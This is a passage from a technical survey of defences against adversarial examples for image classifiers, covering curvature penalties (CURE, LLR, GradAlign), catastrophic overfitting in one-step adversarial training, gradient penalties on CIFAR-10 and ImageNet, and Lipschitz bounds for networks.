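AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines several of these checks into a standard set. It includes versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation, and a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores. It needs no tuning, so evaluators aren't tempted to stop at a weak setting. Passing all these checks does not prove that a model is robust.

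### CURE: penalising curvature

A gradient penalty does not control the error of the linear approximation, but a defender can penalise that error directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, came to this idea by studying adversarial training. They took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and trained it on adversarial examples for 20 more passes through the data. Before and after, they measured the curvature of its loss by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature.

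The flatter network was more robust, but it was also easier to attack efficiently, because on a nearly linear loss one step finds most of the adversarial examples that 20 steps can find. With a budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, the original network had a robust accuracy of 38.0% against FGSM, which takes one step, and 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

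To see why curvature matters, let c be the rise in the loss that would change the answer, g the gradient and ν the largest curvature. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fools the model is at least

( √(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖ ) / ν.

This is the exact distance when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The table applies the formula with c = 1:

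| Gradient norm | Curvature | First-order distance | Distance with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 4 | Infinite | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 10 | 5 |

With a curvature of 4, a tenfold cut in the gradient moves the boundary from 0.5 to only 0.68, and removing the gradient moves it to 0.71. Curvature therefore limits how far any gradient penalty can move the boundary. Reducing the gradient and the curvature together moves it to 5.

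The result is compatible with the account of Goodfellow and colleagues, even though they blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. A model with a linear loss is easy to attack when the loss is steep, but when the loss is shallow, the model is robust all the way to the distance that the gradient indicates.

Penalising the full Hessian would take far too much computation for an image with 3,072 pixel values. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that only a few eigenvalues were large and that the gradient tended to point in a high-curvature direction. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 in the original network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Their method, CURE, therefore measures curvature along a single direction z, the signs of the gradient scaled to length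 1. It adds to the loss a multiple of

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

which is zero if the gradient does not change over a step of length h.

The step length determines the size of the neighbourhood that becomes flat. An infinitesimal step would measure no curvature in a ReLU network, because the network is linear within each piece. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used h = 1.5 and give the pixel range as 0 to 255. On that scale, the step would change each pixel by only 0.03. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would change each pixel by about 7 of the 255 levels, just under the budget of 8 in their tests. The 0-to-1 scale is more likely, because they wanted to measure how the gradient varies across the neighbourhood.

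Applied to networks that had already had ordinary training, CURE raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 from 0.0% to 36.3% on ResNet-18 and to 41.4% on a wider network. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8% on the same networks. CURE is somewhat less robust but takes much less computation, with two backward passes per update compared with about ten for adversarial training against a strong attack.

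Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked the wider network for masking. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD, leaving robust accuracy at 44.5%. Qin and colleagues later tested a published CURE model with a stronger attack that targets every wrong class in turn, using 200 steps and 20 random starts. The model's robust accuracy was 37.6%, about two points lower than under a weak 20-step attack. Most of the robustness CURE adds is therefore real.

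### Penalising the error of the linear approximation

CURE compares gradients at two points, and the loss could still bend in a direction that it does not test. Qin and colleagues search for the worst point in the budget. They define

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x) |,

the largest error of the linear approximation around one image. It resembles Finlay and Oberman's ω, but it applies to a single image and counts errors in both directions. By the triangle inequality, no perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

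In the tanh example at x = 0 with a budget of 0.1, the gradient term is 0.0009 and γ is 0.999, and together they equal the whole margin. A gradient penalty would have acted only on the gradient term.

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises both terms. For each batch, training starts from a random perturbation and takes a few PGD steps to find the δ where the linear approximation fails worst. It then minimises

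ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ · ∇ℓ(x)|,

with λ and μ chosen by experiment. The search resembles adversarial training, except that it looks for the point where the loss is least predictable instead of the point where it is highest.

Both terms contributed in the tests. With γ alone, a CIFAR-10 network reached 49.4% robust accuracy under the strongest attack, and adding the gradient term raised this to 51.1%. On ImageNet, under a somewhat weaker attack, adding the gradient term raised robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%.

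LLR overtook adversarial training when the attack became stronger. On the same CIFAR-10 architecture, adversarial training had 56.8% accuracy under a weak 20-step attack, and LLR had 54.2%. Under an attack that targeted every wrong class, adversarial training fell to 48.8% and LLR to 51.1%. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training may itself mask gradients to some degree.

The largest gain was on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, where LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training reached 39.7%. LLR trained in 7 hours on 128 Google TPU chips, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training, because it needed only 2 PGD steps per update instead of 30. Qin and colleagues did not use the strongest attack on ImageNet because it would have had to run separately for each of the 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, their best LLR networks used 10 or 15 steps, so the fivefold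 saving does not apply there. At an ImageNet budget of 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR had much lower clean accuracy.

### The sudden failure of one-step adversarial training

Linearity also determines whether adversarial training can use a fast attack. One-step training with FGSM takes little more computation than ordinary training, but Wong and colleagues noticed that a network can lose all its robustness within a single pass through the data, which they called catastrophic overfitting.

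*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such failure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, robust accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone testing only with FGSM would have thought the defence had improved sharply.

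Training on FGSM examples minimizes the loss at the one point FGSM picks for each image. The loss there can fall because the network becomes robust, or because the loss surface curves so that the gradient at the image leads to a harmless point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this curvature with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. When training failed in this second way, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

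They reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. After the failure, one filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified fine noise, so a slight change to the image switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

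Wong and colleagues recommended starting FGSM from a random point in the budget. Silva and Najafirad repeat the explanation that this gives a better estimate of the inner maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler reason. The random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. Both methods fail at larger budgets, and training with a random start fell to 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

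Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of

1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) )

to the FGSM training loss, where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The cosine depends only on the directions of the gradients, so GradAlign does not make them smaller. A steep linear model has perfect alignment and no protection, and GradAlign without adversarial training did not significantly improve robustness. Its job is to keep the loss linear enough for FGSM to find strong examples, which training then uses to lower the loss.

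The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five training runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained and tested each network with the same budget.

| Training method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with squared ℓ2 gradient penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM with CURE penalty | 47.3% | 25.4% |
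| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, all three penalties prevented the failure and differed by less than a percentage point. At 16/255, the gradient penalty became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 points across runs. Limiting the gradient's size apparently does not stop its direction from changing when the budget is large.

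AutoAttack gave GradAlign lower robust accuracy than PGD did. At 8/255 accuracy fell by about three points to 44.5%, compared with 42.8% for the random start. A drop of that size is typical of defences that do not mask gradients. At 16/255 accuracy fell from 28.9% to 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe this as the same tendency, but losing more than a quarter of the measured robustness suggests that PGD was missing many adversarial examples at the larger budget.

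GradAlign also made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, because it needs double backpropagation. Two-step PGD with well-chosen settings reached 48.4% at 8/255, slightly more than GradAlign. Qin and colleagues found that two-step adversarial training ends at 0%, but this result shows that the step size and learning-rate schedule matter. At 16/255, two-step training often failed here too, and adding GradAlign raised its average from 9.9% to 29.8%.

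Training failed in a different pattern on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, so GradAlign was not needed to prevent collapse. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1%, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so the worse result with a random start may be an accident of one run.

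### Later work on curvature and fast training

Much of the later research tries to keep the benefit of GradAlign without computing the second derivative. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aligned the class scores at the two points instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then found they could drop the alignment term and keep only the random noise on the image. Unlike Wong and colleagues' random start, this noise becomes part of the image, so it does not use up the attacker's budget.

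*SORA* (2026) changes the attack but not the training loss. It argues that the failure requires high curvature along the gradient, because otherwise the loss would keep rising in that direction and a single step could not overshoot the peak. Training on examples from beyond the peak can distort the loss further, which makes the next step overshoot more. SORA estimates the curvature during training and adjusts the step size to match. This adjustment is consistent with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that a shorter step delays the failure, but it doesn't require shortening the step for every image in advance.

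*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm of the single step, which requires only a few extra calculations on the gradient. In a benchmark that used the same architecture and training protocol for every method, the method took 1.02 times as long as FGSM training. With a noisy start and a consistency term, it reached 49.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, within half a point of the best one-step methods. GradAlign's 44.5% came from a different set-up, so the five-point difference doesn't measure progress. But training time has clearly fallen, from three times that of FGSM to almost the same.

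Researchers have not settled on a cause. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the failure to weight drift, whereas GradAlign and SORA start from the shape of the loss around the image. The two explanations could be compatible, since the edge-detecting filter in the four-filter network grew much larger after the failure while the others did not.

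"Curvature" can also refer to how the loss curves as the weights change, rather than as the input changes, and evidence about one kind does not carry over to the other. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends and found that robustness under AutoAttack was highest at intermediate values. Their explanation concerns the Hessian with respect to the weights, so it does not show that a moderately curved loss around an image is better than a flat one.

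Input curvature also affects explanations of a model's decisions. Many of these explanations, called attributions, use the input gradient to show which pixels mattered, so they change when the gradient changes direction, even if the label stays the same. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) shows that a smaller input Hessian makes attributions more stable under very small perturbations. The paper compares an explicit curvature penalty with a method that reduces curvature by using different learning rates. Both concentrated the tested networks' attention on fewer parts of the image, but the explicit penalty required substantially more computation.

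## What gradient penalties achieve in tests

A plain gradient penalty acts only at the training images, so only tests can show how well it protects against a strong attack. The first tests, in 2017, used small images and mostly one-step attacks. By 2024 the penalty had come within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet.

### One-step attacks on digits and letters

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They trained the same small convolutional network in four ways: normally, with defensive distillation, with one-step adversarial training and with the gradient penalty. They set the penalty's strength to the value that gave the best accuracy under transferred FGSM attacks while keeping at least 97% of the normal network's accuracy on clean images.

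They then made FGSM examples on each network and tried them on all four. The penalised networks resisted examples made on other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3, the size used in its training, but the penalty generally did better for larger ones. In the white-box test, the penalised networks looked vulnerable, and the examples that fooled them fooled the other networks equally well.

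On SVHN, combining the gradient penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against white-box attacks and against adversarial examples made on the unpenalised networks, but no network withstood examples made on a penalised one. An attacker who suspects a gradient penalty could train a penalised substitute, so a defender cannot rely on the good transfer results.

Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty improved robustness as much as adversarial training or more. But their accuracy tests used one-step attacks, and so did their adversarial training. When Zhang and colleagues later tested their own implementation of the penalty on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 0%.

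Seck and colleagues had similarly limited success with their ℓ1 Jacobian penalty. They attacked three ReLU networks on MNIST with white-box FGSM at a budget of 0.3. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 50 doubled robust accuracy, from 22.6% to 45.1% on the best network and from 3.2% to 6.4% on the worst, with no loss of clean accuracy. They wrote that this was clearly not enough to call the models robust. Adding the penalty to one-step adversarial training raised one network's robust accuracy from 95.5% to 97.3% at a moderate coefficient, but lowered it to 94.7% at the highest.

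### Altered digits that also fool people

Some of the altered images that fooled the penalised networks looked like the attacker's target digit. If a person would also read an altered 0 as a 6, it is unfair to count the network's answer as an error. Ross and Doshi-Velez ran a pilot study with 11 people to see how often this happened. Each person saw 30 altered images and gave the two most plausible labels for each. The MNIST images came from an attack that changes one or two pixels at a time until the network predicts a chosen digit. The SVHN images came from a targeted, multi-step version of FGSM.

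| Network under attack | Person chose the attacker's digit, MNIST | Person chose the attacker's digit, SVHN | Mistake was reasonable, MNIST | Mistake was reasonable, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |
| Normal | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person found the attacker's digit plausible or could not recognise any digit. The pattern makes sense if the penalty works, because an attacker who has to change an image more will often change what it shows.

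The evidence is weak, however. The p-values for the difference in unreasonable mistakes between normal and penalised networks were 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The networks in the study also differed from those in the accuracy tests. They used the penalty on the average log probability and trained for only four passes through the data. The study did not include an adversarially trained network, so it cannot show whether the effect is particular to gradient penalties.

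### Stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman tested their finite-difference penalty on larger ReLU networks. They ran four attacks on each image and counted only the most successful. As a further check for gradient masking, they used randomised smoothing, which certified more predictions for a penalised network than for an undefended one.

On CIFAR-10 they compared the penalty with seven-step adversarial training at two budgets:

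| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.1) | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Strong penalty (λ = 1) | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

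The penalty clearly made the network more robust than ordinary training did. Finlay and Oberman report that adversarial training still did about five points better. At a test budget of 8/255, that is true only of the network adversarially trained at 2/255. The one trained at 8/255 beat the network trained with the strong penalty by 12.7 points, although its clean accuracy was 7.3 points lower.

The penalty did better against ℓ2 attacks. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to cause a mistake was 0.81 for the most robust penalised network and 0.74 for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. But both adversarially trained networks had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalised network had the lowest clean accuracy of all, at 79.7%, so the comparison does not show that a penalty beats adversarial training when both are designed for the same attack.

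On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with the squared ℓ2 penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. They reported top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest scores. Under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the stronger penalty raised top-5 accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.1% to 89.7%. At 8/255, the penalised network's accuracy was only 4.1%. The experiment shows that the penalty is practical on ImageNet, but they did not compare it with adversarial training, the leading defence, because training that baseline would have taken too long.

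### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made that comparison with a Swin transformer, an image classifier that relates patches of an image to one another. They started from a network with ordinary pre-training and trained it for 100 passes through ImageNet to minimise

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L(x)‖₁,

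where ε is 4/255. The network receives pixel values divided by their standard deviation, σ, so a change of ε in a pixel is a change of ε/σ at the network's input. Dividing the whole expression by 0.8 shows that the penalty is 1.5 times the first-order estimate of how much an attacker can raise the loss. Training used only unperturbed images, apart from the usual data augmentation.

The adversarial baseline started from the same kind of pre-trained network and used three PGD steps per update, following the leading ImageNet recipe of the time. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack:

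| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, the gradient penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy. It took 1.85 seconds per batch on eight GPUs, compared with 2.94 seconds for adversarial training.

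Several checks make gradient masking an unlikely explanation. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's component attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. The penalised network had 63.6% accuracy on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network but about 54% under direct PGD, so attacks using its own gradient were more effective. Its robust accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

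The penalty also avoided the sudden failure of one-step adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this failure when they trained another Swin transformer on FGSM examples with a random start. At one point, that model had 52% accuracy against FGSM but less than 10% against 100 steps of PGD.

### Why smooth activations matter

The penalty formula was almost the same as in earlier work, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for an explanation in the network. Swin transformers use GeLU, which resembles ReLU but curves smoothly near zero, where ReLU has a kink. To isolate GeLU's effect, they took a pre-trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or with SiLU, another smooth function. They briefly retrained each version to recover the lost accuracy, then trained it with the penalty and with adversarial training.

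| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one point with adversarial training. With the penalty, the ReLU network's clean accuracy was 16.94%, which shows that its training had failed altogether.

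A single unit shows why a kink causes trouble. Suppose its output is ReLU(x + b), where b is trainable and x + b is 0.1. The slope with respect to x is 1 and stays at 1 when b changes slightly, so the second backward pass produces a zero gradient for b. Yet lowering b by a little more than 0.1 would switch the unit off and cut the slope to zero. With GeLU, the slope is 0.58 and falls at a rate of 0.79 as b falls. Training can use that rate to reduce the slope, and lowering b by 0.1 would bring it to about 0.50.

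Training can still reduce a ReLU network's gradient by shrinking its weights, but the penalty's derivative doesn't account for which units an update will switch on or off. An update that should lower the penalty may therefore switch on units that make the network steeper. Etmann argued that averaging over a batch softens these jumps, but the averaging was evidently not enough on this ResNet-50.

Gradient penalties can work with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman used one to reach 41.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. ReLU seems to become a problem at the penalty strength needed to match adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same training recipe for all three activations, so ReLU might have done better with a recipe designed for it. They also found that penalty training could collapse even on smooth networks unless they started with a very low learning rate and used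 an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The optimiser may therefore have contributed as much as the activation to some of the earlier failures.

### Trading clean accuracy for robustness

A stronger penalty makes the network flatter but less able to distinguish similar classes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues weighted the penalty by λ and the ordinary loss by 2 − λ. Raising λ from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy at 4/255 from 51.58% to 52.48%, the highest they found, and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The gap in robust accuracy to adversarial training shrank to 3.64 points, but the penalised network was no longer slightly more accurate on clean images.

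### Making the gradient follow edges

The gradients of robust networks often look like faint drawings of the image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the resemblance by comparing the gradient's size at each pixel with how sharply the brightness changes there. The correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin transformer and +0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained ones.

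To test whether this pattern produces robustness or only accompanies it, they trained a network to align its gradients with edges. The penalty used the cosine between the edge map and the gradient of one class's score, so, like GradAlign, it did not directly limit the gradient's size. The network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255. That robust accuracy is well below what the ordinary gradient penalty achieved, but far above the undefended network's 0%.

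Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took this as evidence that gradients resembling the image directly cause robustness, but their failed variants support only a narrower conclusion. When they trained a network to align only the absolute values of its gradient with the edges, the values did align, but the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. Concentrating the gradient on the edges is therefore not enough to make a network robust. The successful version may also have made the gradient smaller indirectly, though its penalty did not require this.

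### Why the gap grows with the budget

The penalty's disadvantage on ImageNet grew from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. At larger budgets, up to 32/255, it stayed below ten points under PGD. Finlay and Oberman found the same trend on CIFAR-10, where the strong penalty trailed the best adversarially trained network by 1.7 points at 2/255 and 12.7 points at 8/255.

The smallest ImageNet gaps probably understate how far the gradient penalty trails adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their adversarial baseline at 4/255 and acknowledged that training at a smaller budget might have widened the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that it would have. In a test at 2/255, the network trained at 2/255 was six points more robust than the one trained at 8/255.

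A first-order penalty should lose accuracy over longer distances, and measurements of the two Swin transformers fit this explanation. The two networks were almost the same at clean validation images, where the average ℓ2 norm of the gradient was 0.31 for both and the average largest curvature was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. But along the path towards an adversarial example, the gradient and the curvature relative to the gradient both grew faster in the penalised network. Its loss also deviated from a straight line between random points in the budget by more than twice as much, on average, as the adversarially trained network's.

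Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network overfits to clean images, becoming flat at those images but not around them. Penalising the gradient at images with random noise added raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, perhaps because the network is steep in only a few directions and random noise rarely points along them. The success of local linearity regularisation, which does act on the region around each image, also suggests that the plain penalty controls too little of that region.

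The cause is not settled, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the curvature but did not change it to see whether the gap would close. They also found differences that curvature does not obviously explain. The adversarially trained network had large gradients on most of the clean images it misclassified, whereas the penalised network often had small ones. Adversarial training also produced unusually small gradients in the green colour channel, but doubling the penalty on green slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

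### How much training time the penalty saves

The table shows training times as multiples of ordinary training time in the experiments of Ross and Doshi-Velez, Finlay and Oberman, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, in that order.

| Images | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST | Slightly over 2 | About 3, with one step |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 5.3 to 5.9, with seven steps |
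| ImageNet | 2.5 | 3.9, with three steps |

A gradient penalty can replace multi-step adversarial training and use less computation, but it may not use less than the best one-step methods. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted two passes through the network for an ordinary update, five for the penalty and eight for three-step adversarial training. Each attack step adds two passes, so one-step adversarial training needs only four. One-step training collapsed on their Swin transformer, but newer one-step methods avoid the collapse on CIFAR-10.

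Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tried to avoid input gradients altogether. They observed that for a given layer input z, applying ReLU has the same effect as removing one direction from it:

ReLU(z) = z − v(v · z),

where v is the negative part of z, scaled to length 1. If z is (3, −4), for example, v points along the second axis, and removing that direction leaves (3, 0). Multiplying v by the transposed weights of the earlier layers gives a direction in the input image. A network with L layers yields at most L − 1 such directions for each image, and the new penalty discourages the network from responding strongly along them.

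In tests on MNIST, attacks depended on these directions. Removing them from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Johnson and Rim put the extra computation at 2.8 PGD steps, slightly less than three-step adversarial training requires.

Johnson and Rim measured the perturbation budget as a share of the image's ℓ2 norm. For an image with a norm of 10, a budget of 0.02 allows an ℓ2 perturbation of only 0.2. Networks trained with the gradient penalty matched 40-step adversarial training up to a budget of 0.012 and three-step adversarial training up to 0.02, then fell behind. One would expect the gap to grow, as it did, because the penalty is another local approximation. They do not claim that the result carries over to larger images.

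### The leading scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top classifiers have 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. Both combine adversarial training with MeanSparse, which is applied after training and removes small variations in the network's internal features. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. A stronger attack could also lower these scores.

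The leading ImageNet model is about ten points ahead of the best gradient-penalty result of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, but it is also a larger Swin transformer. Among the adversarially trained models they tested, the larger version was 3.4 points more robust than the size they used for the penalty. The penalty lowered the Swin transformer's clean accuracy by 6.4 points, which is typical of robust models. Adversarial training lowered it by 7.0 points, and Bunzel found that the robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture.

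The gap on CIFAR-10 is much larger, but most of it does not come from using a penalty instead of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a small residual network on this dataset and measured 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. Both figures are more than 30 points below the leaderboard's best and also below the 44.5% that GradAlign reached in 2020, which suggests that the training recipe was weak.

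Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from using more data and compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack by training with the TRADES loss on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. The training run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The penalty experiments on CIFAR-10 used far less data, so it is unclear how much a gradient penalty would benefit from training on this much.

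To predict the effect of further scaling, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the loss to

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other quantities are constants estimated from the results. They let B and E vary with the quality of the synthetic images. More weights and more data shrink the first two terms but leave E, which limits how robust the network can become.

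The fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as the researchers' best network used. They concluded that progress depends on better algorithms and architectures rather than on scale alone.

People also score only about 90% on these images. In a small study, people looked at images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. From their answers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the attack's images no longer fit their original labels. A network could therefore score 100% on this benchmark only by giving some images labels that people would call wrong.

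## Holding down the Lipschitz constant layer by layer

A limit on the Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at the training images. Engineers cannot compute the constant of a large network, but they can limit the constant of each layer and combine these limits into one for the whole network.

### The product bound

If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, the two together can increase it at most sixfold. For a layer f with constant L₁, followed by a layer g with constant L₂,

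‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − y‖.

Repeating the argument shows that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants.

A linear layer computes Wx + b. The bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on the weight matrix W. For ℓ2 distances, the constant is the largest singular value of W, or spectral norm. A matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. For ℓ∞ distances, the constant is the largest ℓ1 norm of any row of W. ReLU has a constant of 1 in both norms, so it doesn't change the product of the layers' constants.

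The layers' constants multiply, so ten layers with a constant of 1.5 give a bound of about 58 for the whole network. With a constant of 0.9, the bound is 0.35 and the signal fades as it passes through. Most designs therefore aim for a constant of 1 in every layer. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, point out that this choice loses little generality, because any function with a constant of L is a 1-Lipschitz function multiplied by L.

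### How loose the bound can be

Suppose a layer doubles changes in its first input and cuts changes in its second input to a tenth. Its weight matrix is diag(2, 0.1), which has those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The next layer does the reverse, with matrix diag(0.1, 2). Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product bound is 4. But the two matrices multiply to diag(0.2, 0.2), so the true constant is 0.2. The product bound describes the worst case, in which both layers stretch the same direction most. Here the second layer shrinks the direction that the first stretches most, so the bound is 20 times too high.

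This mismatch can be very large in deep networks. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied very wide networks with random weights and no biases, as they might be at the start of training. A wide square layer with such weights has a largest singular value of about 2.8, so ten of them give a product bound of about 33,000. Dirksen and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, the network's true ℓ2 constant grows with the number of hidden layers L only as √(1 + ln L), which is 1 for one layer and about 1.8 for ten. Training changes the weights, so the result does not show how loose the bound is for a trained classifier.

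Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is not practical. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Scaman and Virmaux that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

A defender can instead train a network whose product bound is fairly tight. If every singular value of a square matrix is 1, the matrix is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects its input without stretching or shrinking it. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the mismatch in the example cannot arise between the linear layers. The nonlinear functions between them can still make the true constant smaller than the bound.

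### Penalising weights that are not orthogonal

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pulled the weights towards orthogonality with the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

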